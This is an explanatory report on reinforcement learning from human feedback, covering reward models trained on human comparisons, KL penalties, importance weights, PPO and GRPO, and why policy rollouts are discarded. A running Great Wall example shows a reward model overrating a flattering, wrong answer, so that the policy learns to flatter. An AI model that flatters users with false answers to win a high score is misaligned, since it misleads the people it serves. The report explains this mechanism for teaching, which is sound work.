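# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the separate reward model and what happens to the policy's own outputs

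## Policies, comparisons and the data that RLHF produces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks such as writing helpful replies, where most people can say which of two replies they like better but hardly anyone could write a formula for a good one. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a pretrained language model that continued passages from books and summarised articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained on a wide range of written instructions.

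The usual pipeline has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. Next, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, people say which they prefer, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give any prompt and response a single score. Most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the difference between two responses' scores to the probability that a person prefers one to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them all without human input, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

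So users talk to a different model from the one trained on human judgement. Describing exactly which data reaches each model requires a few terms.

### The language model as a policy

A language model assigns probabilities to text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. It produces a response by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model writes it with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

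In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the term to language models. The prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability of writing that response to that prompt. The term doesn't imply a plan or a set of principles. From here on, "the policy" means the language model under training, and a rollout is a response it writes during reinforcement learning. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is called the reference model (ρ below). They use it to measure how far training has moved the policy and to limit that movement.

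A small example will serve throughout. A user writes that the Great Wall of China must be visible from the Moon, and asks whether that is right. Suppose only three responses are possible:

- A is correct and plain: no, it is not visible from the Moon.
- B gives the same answer, padded with several paragraphs about the history of the wall.
- C is flattering and wrong: what a sharp observation, yes, the wall is easy to see from there.

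The starting policy writes A with probability 0.50, B with 0.45 and C with 0.05. A real policy has more possible responses than anyone could list, and a response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.00003. The arithmetic works the same way with three responses.

### On-policy, off-policy and the distance between two policies

Suppose that after some reinforcement learning the policy writes A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30 and C with 0.20. Flattery has become more common and padding less common. A response sampled from this newer policy is on-policy for it, while responses from the starting policy or another company's model are off-policy. Both versions of the policy can write the same response, but with different frequencies. A hundred responses from the starting policy contain about five Cs, and a hundred from the newer policy contain about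 twenty, so estimating the newer policy's behaviour from the older responses would make flattery seem rarer than it is.

In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is slightly blurred. Ouyang and colleagues generated 512 rollouts at a time from the policy, split them into eight groups of 64, and updated the policy on each group in turn. By the time they reached the eighth group, the policy had already changed seven times since generating those rollouts. People still call such training on-policy because the policy is only a few updates past the version that generated the data.

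The standard measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then average these logarithms over the responses of the policy under training:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

In the example, this is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.50) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05), or about 0.16. The result is zero only when the two policies are identical. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. Averaging over the starting policy's responses instead, and inverting the ratio, gives about 0.11 for the same two policies.

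RLHF uses the divergence to limit how far the policy moves from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a constant times each rollout's log-ratio from its score. For C the log-ratio is ln 4, about 1.39, so C is penalized for having become four times as likely. B has become rarer, so its log-ratio is negative and it gets a small bonus. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid.

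### The importance weight

Old responses can still say something about a new policy if each one counts for more or less than one. The general rule, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state it, covers any quantity l whose average someone wants under a distribution P₁ when the data came from P₀:

average of l under P₁ = average of (P₁/P₀) × l under P₀

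The ratio P₁/P₀ is the importance weight. For the newer policy relative to the starting one, the weights are 0.50/0.50 = 1 for A, 0.30/0.45 = 2/3 for B and 0.20/0.05 = 4 for C. A hundred stored responses from the starting policy might contain 50 As, 45 Bs and 5 Cs. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives 50, 30 and 20, which are the newer policy's proportions, without the need to generate new responses.

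The estimate has high variance because all the information about flattery now comes from five responses, each counted four times. If the stored hundred happened to contain three Cs, the estimate of C's share would be 12%, and with seven it would be 28%. Neither count would be unusual. The rule also requires the old policy to have had some chance of writing every response that the new one writes. Language models meet this condition in principle, because they give every possible response a probability above zero, but the estimate still leaves out any response that never turned up in the sample.

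The problem is worse for longer responses because a response's weight, like its probability, is a product over its tokens. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes a little over seven times as likely (1.01²⁰⁰).

### Where each stage's data goes

InstructGPT is a convenient case because Ouyang and colleagues published the sizes of their datasets.

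| Data | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts | People | Nobody; they were there to imitate | The policy, before reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons on about 33,000 prompts | Mostly supervised policies, sometimes policies from reinforcement learning | People, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt | The reward model |
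| 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 prompts | The current policy | The reward model | The current policy |

Most of the prompts used in the comparisons, and all of those used in the reinforcement learning, were requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. The mix of tasks was similar in both, but the reinforcement learning prompts had no human responses or labels attached.

Comparisons train only the reward model, even when they are plentiful. For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine responses for each of some 33,000 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 responses in total, which is about as many as there were rollouts. The proportions vary widely between projects. For continuing text in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons of four responses each and 2 million rollouts, or a hundred rollouts for every response that a person had looked at.

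An earlier policy wrote those labelled responses. In the simplest version of the pipeline, they all come from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where reinforcement learning starts. RLHF therefore does keep some of the policy's own writing as labelled data, namely what it wrote before reinforcement learning changed it. Sometimes the responses come from other models instead. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many different models. When a person asked who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, and GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa but noted that this might have changed. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer who trains a third model with that comparison is using off-policy data from the start.

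Rollouts are used for the shortest time. Together with their scores, they make up what this report calls policy-side data, as distinct from the human comparisons. In InstructGPT's training, the policy wrote 256,000 rollouts in 500 batches, and each rollout contributed to one update of the policy. Ziegler and colleagues trained on each batch four times. The rollouts also train a value function, a helper network that estimates what score to expect, but it exists only to steady the policy's updates. After that, nobody uses the rollouts again as training data, though a company may still keep them in log files.

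### Three losses

Each of these routes leaves something unused. "Loss" here means something given up, not the quantity that training is meant to minimize.

The policy never trains on the labellers' comparisons. If a labeller marks response A as better than response C, that label could have trained the policy directly to write A more often and C less. Instead, it adjusts the reward model, which later scores whatever responses the policy writes. The label can affect the policy only through these scores, so if the reward model has learned the wrong lesson from its comparisons and scores a flattering response like C highly, the policy will learn to flatter. The policy does train on the demonstrations, but these are examples to copy and don't judge one response against another. The advantage of a separate reward model is that it can score hundreds of thousands of new responses that no person will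 ever read.

The reward model never trains on the new rollouts. In the standard arrangement that Ackermann and colleagues describe, it trains only on the supervised model's replies, while the policy it scores becomes less and less like that model. In the example, if the starting policy writes both responses in each pair, only about 10 pairs in 100 contain at least one C (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), compared with 36 in 100 if the newer policy wrote them. The reward model's training data therefore contains plenty of padding but very little flattery, even as flattery becomes common in the policy's responses.

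Saving the rollouts alone would not fix this, because their scores came from the reward model, and training it on its own scores would add no information about what people prefer. That information has to come from outside, and the obvious source is more human labelling, which some projects do pay for. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting comparisons on the best current policy, although most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies.

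Later versions of the policy never train on earlier rollouts either. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 rollouts on 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times. The policy wrote a new response each time, and the earlier responses and their scores were not used again. The training run did use other stored data. To stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text from GPT-3's original training set, eight examples for every rollout.

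This practice has continued since InstructGPT and spread beyond human feedback. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) study a common way of training reasoning models. The policy writes a group of responses to each problem, and an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, replaces the reward model. This method also discards each rollout after a single update, which they call sample-inefficient. But they also caution that a language model's policy drifts quickly with each update, so stored rollouts go stale and can destabilise training that reuses them.

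## How human comparisons train the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. Developers change its last layer so that it produces a score instead of text, then train it on people's choices. The main equation used in this training comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons.

### From responses to labels

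*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) sets out the textbook version, in which each comparison covers two responses from the supervised model. In the Great Wall example, a labeller might see the plain answer A next to the padded answer B and pick A. The dataset then gains one entry containing the prompt, the two responses and the choice.

Projects collect comparisons in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, since labellers have to read the prompt anyway and may as well judge more than two responses to it. Other developers ask how much better one response is than another. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that labellers can't declare a tie. The developers still reduced the answers to a plain choice before training on them.

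In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute numbers and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers, even though a mark out of ten might seem more informative.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model converts the text it reads into a long list of numbers, which serves as its internal representation of that text. Liu and colleagues give the length of the list as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. Normally the last layer turns this list into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and add one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and sums the results:

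r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the list for prompt x and response y, and η is the set of weights. The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless.

Because the reward model starts as a language model, it doesn't have to learn English or facts about the Moon from the labels. If some number in the list already rises when a response is padded, training only has to give that number a negative weight, which then applies to every prompt, including those no labeller has seen. In practice, developers also adjust the rest of the network, so the list itself changes during training.

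### Fitting the scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

σ gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose the true scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, where "true" means only that they match how often people choose each response. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 labellers in 100 pick A.

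To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss. For each label in which A won, the loss is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

With scores of 1 for A and 0 for B, the loss is 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the labeller picked B instead, the two scores swap places in the formula and the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The loss in this example is therefore about four times as large when the labeller picks the response that the model scored lower.

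The slope of this loss determines how far each label moves the scores. Its size is one minus the predicted probability of the option the labeler chose. When both scores are 0, every label has a weight of 0.5, so 73 labels for A and 27 for B widen the gap in A's favor. At a gap of 1, each label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and each label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. The 73 labels for A and 27 for B then cancel out, and the gap stops growing because the predicted share of choices matches the actual share. The starting policy writes both A and B very often, so this pair has plenty of labels, and the example assumes that the reward model gets both scores right, with 1 for A and 0 for B.

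Because people disagree about A and B, the average loss on this pair never falls to zero. Even with perfect scores, it is about 0.58 per label, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin.

Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the labels people gave most probable. If the lists φ stay fixed and only the weights change, it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists. Many existing statistical results therefore apply, including a formula for how much information a comparison provides. Other things equal, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.20 for A against B, and only 0.01 when 99 people in 100 would agree. Developers with a limited budget can use such formulas to decide which pairs to show people,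 and they do better to choose pairs of responses that are unlike each other but about equally likely to win.

### Scores without a zero, and the few labels on C

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101 and 100 would fit the labels on A and B as well as 1 and 0. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response about the Great Wall, and nothing to the scores of responses about cooking, would leave every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for A therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating reward models on comparisons held back from training, and on how the resulting policy behaves, instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

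Developers still have to choose a zero point for the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original language model's responses.

People's preferences between C, the flattering and wrong response, and the other two are harder to estimate because fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting policy writes contain C (see the previous section). In 1,000 such pairs, about 450 compare A with B, 50 compare A with C and 45 compare B with C. The other 455 contain the same response twice and carry no information. With 450 labels, the estimated share of people who prefer A to B has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For a similarly strong preference, 50 labels would give a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

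Only a hundred pairs would yield about five comparisons of A with C and four or five of B with C. If C lost all of them, no finite score for C would fit best, because the loss would keep falling as the score went down. C's final score would then depend on when training stopped. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the more general point that Bradley-Terry estimates can become unstable when the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected.

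A neural reward model doesn't store a separate score for each response, so labels on flattering responses to other prompts also help it estimate C's score. But the same policy wrote those responses, and if it rarely flatters, there are few such labels for any prompt. A later section covers what happens when C's score is wrong.

### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues established much of current practice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.

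In the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their labellers. They paid the labellers for a training period, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

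Stiennon and colleagues also changed when the reward model was retrained. Ziegler and colleagues had retrained it 19 times during a single run of policy training, as new labels arrived. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in large batches, trained a reward model on all the labels so far, and kept it fixed while they trained a policy against it. They could then collect another batch and repeat the process. They made the change to improve the quality of the labels, although Ziegler and colleagues had found that retraining during the run helped on the same task. Over the project, they trained four generations of reward model, and the training set grew from about 10,800 labels to about 65,000.

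So "fixed" applied to each policy's training run, not to the whole project. The labelled summaries also came from a wider range of sources than in the textbook version. According to the published counts, more than two-fifths of the final comparisons included human-written summaries, and a little over a fifth included summaries from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers admit that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

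Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of pairs from one supervised model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%), though the margins of error overlap. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

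The accuracy of the reward model has to be read against these figures. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the summary that a labeller had picked:

| Who wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | Reward model agrees with a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 69.7% |
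| Policy after reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.3% |

A reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, because it can learn the majority preference without copying individual labellers' deviations from it. For example, if 73% of labellers prefer A to B, a reward model that always ranks A first agrees with 73% of them, while two labellers picked at random agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

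The drop in the last row is weak evidence that the reward model fails on the policy's new outputs, because people found those pairs harder too. The reward model had also trained on several thousand pairs from earlier, smaller policies of the same kind.

Other tests showed more clearly what the reward model had learned. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was worse at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. Other people preferred these human-edited versions 76% of the time, but the reward model scored them higher only 63% of the time. A model with this bias toward length would tend to score a padded response like B too high.

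Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Still, the reward model's scores were good enough to train a policy. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on those scores to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

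### Why developers train a separate model

The most obvious reason to train a separate reward model is the amount of labelling people would otherwise have to do. Each of the final policies in the summarisation project trained on about a million rollouts, 15 times the number of comparisons collected over the whole project, and those comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. People would also be too slow, because the policy can't learn from a batch of rollouts until the batch has been scored. Ziegler and colleagues asked people about only a small fraction of the rollouts, and they still had to program their training runs to pause whenever the labellers fell behind.

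A trained reward model returns a score as soon as the policy finishes a response. Developers can use it as often as they can pay for the computing, and they can reuse it across training runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with different penalties for diverging from the supervised model. Separately, they used reward models to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries of the same post. Neither experiment would have been practical if a person had to give every score.

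Human labels are still expensive, even with this saving. Lambert puts a small contract with a data company at around $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries. He says many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use labels from another AI model or a ready-made reward model instead.

Another reason people give is that judging a response is easier than writing one. Lambert says this, as do Liu and colleagues, and it's easy to believe for a poem or a tactful refusal. But the summarisation project didn't test whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time. A fair test would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries to train a supervised model on, which Stiennon and colleagues decided was too expensive.

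People can judge comparisons easily, which is a reason to collect them, but not necessarily to train a separate reward model on them. Some methods, covered in their own section below, train the policy on the comparisons directly.

### What a comparison leaves out

A label in favour of A records that A was preferred, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap from how often people choose A, and so treats frequency as a measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that the two can differ. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, and a safe dose of a medicine to a dangerous one. The model would give both gaps the same size, though the difference in dose matters far more. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from labels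 on similar pairs.

Some developers have tried to account for the strength of each preference. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss based on the labeller's rating, so that stronger preferences require a bigger gap in scores. When training on its HelpSteer2 dataset, Nvidia multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, with larger multipliers for stronger preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls such fixes ad hoc because they weren't derived from a model of how people assign ratings. It proposes replacing them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for graded answers. This is tidier, but the grades are still noisy. Stiennon and colleagues recorded labellers' confidence on a nine-point scale and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, though still worth including.

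The label doesn't record the labeller's reasons either. In one of their difficult cases, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote about her dread of shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but missed most of the point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The votes reflect a disagreement about accuracy and coverage, but the training data contains only which summary each labeller picked. The label also doesn't show which words were at fault, because it applies to the whole response, as does the reward model's score. Lambert mentions methods that collect feedback on individual tokens or in written comments, though these make data collection more complicated.

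A response can win a comparison without being good. If a labeller sees only B and C, B wins despite its padding, and if both responses are wrong, the labeller picks the less wrong one. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such pairs if the labels are sound.

Finally, the standard loss doesn't account for who gave each label. A 73% share for A could mean that every labeller leans towards A but sometimes picks B. It could also mean that 73% always want the short answer and 27% always want the history. With one label per person, both cases produce the same data and scores, although the 27% might be better served by a different response. Liu and colleagues treat this as a question about what developers are trying to estimate, such as an average preference, a separate one for each group or one for each person.

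One extension gives each labeller a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, a labeller with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time. The fit can then rely more on consistent labellers, but it still assumes that the same scores underlie everyone's choices. It also assumes that a labeller is equally reliable on every subject, though newer versions relax this assumption.

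Liu and colleagues also ask how much confidence the scores deserve. Statisticians can calculate margins of error when a fixed set of items, such as chess players, is compared repeatedly. But a reward model has to score responses that didn't exist when people gave their labels, and those labels may come from adaptively chosen pairs and from labellers who disagree. Calculating reliable margins of error under those conditions is still largely an open problem.

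## How the policy learns from the score, and why its outputs are then dropped

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy without collecting more human labels. Training repeats a short cycle, which Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 times for InstructGPT.

### One training step

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the program records the probability of every token the policy chose.
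3. The reward model reads each prompt with its response and returns one score.
4. The program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
5. It works out each response's advantage, meaning how much better the response did than expected for that prompt.
6. It adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.
7. It drops the batch and draws new prompts.

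Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, a term that comes from slot machines. The policy receives one prompt, writes one response and gets one reward, and the episode ends before the user can reply.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because a smaller reward model used less compute and training one at the larger size could be unstable. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. This makes the scores easier to read, but it shouldn't change what the policy learns, because step 5 compares each score with an expected score that shifts by the same amount.

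### From a score to a change in the policy

Written out, the policy's training objective is

J = average of [ r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ]

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the responses that the current policy π writes to them. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty. InstructGPT's full objective has another term for the pretraining text that the researchers mixed in.

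To improve J, the program needs its gradient, that is, how J would change with a small change in each of the policy's weights. It can't get this by summing over every possible response, because there are too many. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way around the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

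gradient of J = average of [ R(y) × gradient of ln π(y | x) ]

where R(y) is the score minus the penalty. The average is again over the current policy's responses, so the program can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. This is the policy gradient, and the plain version of the estimate is called REINFORCE.

The gradient estimate is noisy, but subtracting a baseline from R(y) reduces the noise. Subtracting the same number from every response's R(y) doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and so the gradients of ln π average out to zero. A good baseline is the average reward for that prompt, and R(y) minus this baseline is the advantage.

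In the Great Wall example, suppose the reward model gives the plain answer A a score of 1 and the padded answer B a score of 0, as before. It has seen few labels on the flattering answer C and overrates it at 2. Suppose also that this toy policy stores one adjustable number per response, and that a response's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. (A real language model does the same for each possible next token.) The push on each response is then its probability times its advantage. Leaving the penalty aside:

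| Response | Score | Push under the starting policy (average score 0.6) | Push under the newer policy (average score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 1 | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B, padded | 0 | 0.45 × (−0.6) = −0.27 | 0.30 × (−0.9) = −0.27 |
| C, flattering | 2 | 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07 | 0.20 × 1.1 = 0.22 |

C has the largest advantage from the start, but the starting policy produces it so rarely that A gets the largest upward push. Once C makes up a fifth of the responses, it gets most of the upward push.

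The penalty weakens this effect. With β at 0.5, the newer policy loses 0.69 for each C it writes, and the push on C falls from 0.22 to about 0.10. Training would settle where score minus penalty is the same for all three responses, with C at about 40%. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest J would write C every time.

### Which tokens get the credit

So far, the whole response has received one advantage, though some words may have mattered much more than others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a response as a series of decisions. At each step, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. The reward usually arrives only at the end, although InstructGPT's training program applied the KL penalty at each token.

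PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses the value function to divide credit among the parts of a response. The value function is a network that estimates the final score from the prompt and the text so far. For the Great Wall prompt, its estimate might start at 0.6, the starting policy's average. If the response opens with "What a sharp observation", the estimate might rise to 1.9. The final score is 2, so the opening words account for 1.3 of the response's advantage of 1.4, and everything after them accounts for 0.1.

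Such estimates are less noisy than the final score, but when the value function is wrong, the credit is wrong too. Shen and colleagues describe the usual compromise, generalized advantage estimation, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, a token gets credit only for the change in the estimate immediately after it. When λ is 1, the token gets the final score minus the estimate just before it, so the value function's later estimates no longer matter.

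### PPO's clipped ratio

PPO stands for proximal policy optimization. It lets a program make several updates from one batch while limiting how far each rollout can move the policy. For every token in a rollout, the program computes

ratio = probability of the token now / probability of the token when the policy wrote it

and then maximizes the average of

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

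The clip function holds the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a common value, and a token had probability 0.50 when the policy wrote it, the limits correspond to probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises until its probability reaches 0.60 and is flat after that, so there is no gradient to push it further. If its advantage is negative, the objective goes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.40. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.35, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective uses it and the gradient still pulls the probability back up.

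The ratio is the importance weight from the first section, applied to one token. At the first update after the policy writes a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. By the last of the eight groups in each InstructGPT batch, the ratios were correcting for seven updates. They correct only for the change in how likely the policy is to choose each token, not for the change in how often it reaches that point in the response. So the method works best when the policy has hardly changed since it wrote the rollouts.

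GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipped ratio but has no value function. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE-type methods also have no value function. In their simplest form, they multiply the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the response's advantage, without clipping.

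Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function now dominate the training of language models.

### InstructGPT's counts

Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model, and labellers wrote the rest. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total.

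The 256,000 rollouts went into about 4,000 updates, one update each, and nobody ranked or rated any of them to produce the training signal.

The reward model in this project also made only one pass through its comparisons, because after that it started to overfit and did worse on new data. Supervised fine-tuning made 16 passes through the demonstrations. But developers can reuse old comparisons to train the next reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, while the standard pipeline has no later use for rollouts.

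### Two projects from 2026

Developers now go further and discard human labels they already have. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, ending with RLHF. For that last stage, the team considered three public datasets of human preferences and chose HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. After removing examples with empty or broken responses, they had 75,815 pairs. They used the prompts from those pairs for reinforcement learning and left out the responses and labels, which they used only to analyse the dataset.

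The policy generated its own responses, and an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them. Chang and colleagues preferred this to training on the labelled pairs directly because the reward would apply to the policy's own responses. They also needed prompts whose responses the reward model could score well. HelpSteer3, another of the three datasets, had more varied tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring them, and the policy got worse at science questions and following instructions.

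The RLHF stage raised the policy's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, from 83% to 89%. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the rate rose from 39% to 53%. These results show that the stage can work without the dataset's labels, but the labels might still have helped, since the team reports no run that also used them. Skywork's model scored the responses people had chosen about 4 points higher on average than the ones they had rejected, but this average doesn't show how often the model and the labellers disagreed on particular pairs.

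In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly study a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing between them. They trained it partly on 12,000 examples with written human critiques. To test whether a better reward model produces a better policy, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on questions from HelpSteer3 for 100 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 questions per step. They did not use the dataset's responses, preference labels or critiques to train the policy.

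The choice here was partly good experimental practice. Li and colleagues trained four policies from the same starting point on the same questions, and changed only the reward model. The policy trained with EnGRICH's reward model passed 87.1% of the prompts in a test of precise instruction following, compared with 83.7% for the policy whose reward model learned only from which response won. The human critiques therefore affected the policy only through the reward model. The critiques alone don't explain the improvement, because a rival method that also used them reached only 84.1%.

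### Old responses give the wrong average

The mathematical reason for dropping rollouts is that the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. Suppose a developer keeps a hundred responses from the starting policy in the Great Wall example and uses them, uncorrected, to update the newer one. The 50 As, 45 Bs and 5 Cs have an average score of 0.6. With that average subtracted, the pushes on A, B and C are 0.20, −0.27 and 0.07. These are correct for the starting policy, but the newer policy's gradient is 0.05, −0.27 and 0.22.

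Here the error happens to help, because it slows the growth of flattery. But if C had been a rare and excellent answer, the same error would have made the policy slower to learn to write it.

The argument for baselines also fails with old responses. When responses are fresh, leaving out the baseline adds noise without changing the average push, but with the stored hundred it changes the average too. Each C pushes C up by 2 × 0.8, and each A pushes C down by 1 × 0.2 because it competes for the same probability. With 5 Cs and 50 As, the average push on C is (8 − 10) / 100, or −0.02, so without a baseline the same data make C less likely.

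Importance weights fix both problems on average. In this example, the weights from the first section restore the newer policy's pushes exactly. The mathematics therefore allows old rollouts to be used, provided they are not treated as if they were new. The weights also add noise, which a later section on replay discusses.

In practice, even new rollouts are slightly off-policy. In two training stages, the Rufus-Air team generated responses with less precise arithmetic than it used for the updates, so generation and training gave the same token slightly different probabilities. The model also sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and generation and training didn't always pick the same ones. The team recorded the choices made during generation and reused them in training to remove that part of the mismatch. Developers accept and correct for small differences between the policy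 that wrote a response and the policy under training. How large a difference they can tolerate is partly an empirical question. Yang and colleagues list off-policy training with a value function among the techniques that are well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning but little explored for language models.

### A score carries no new human judgement

Stored scores add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model computes each score from the text using weights already fixed by the human comparisons.

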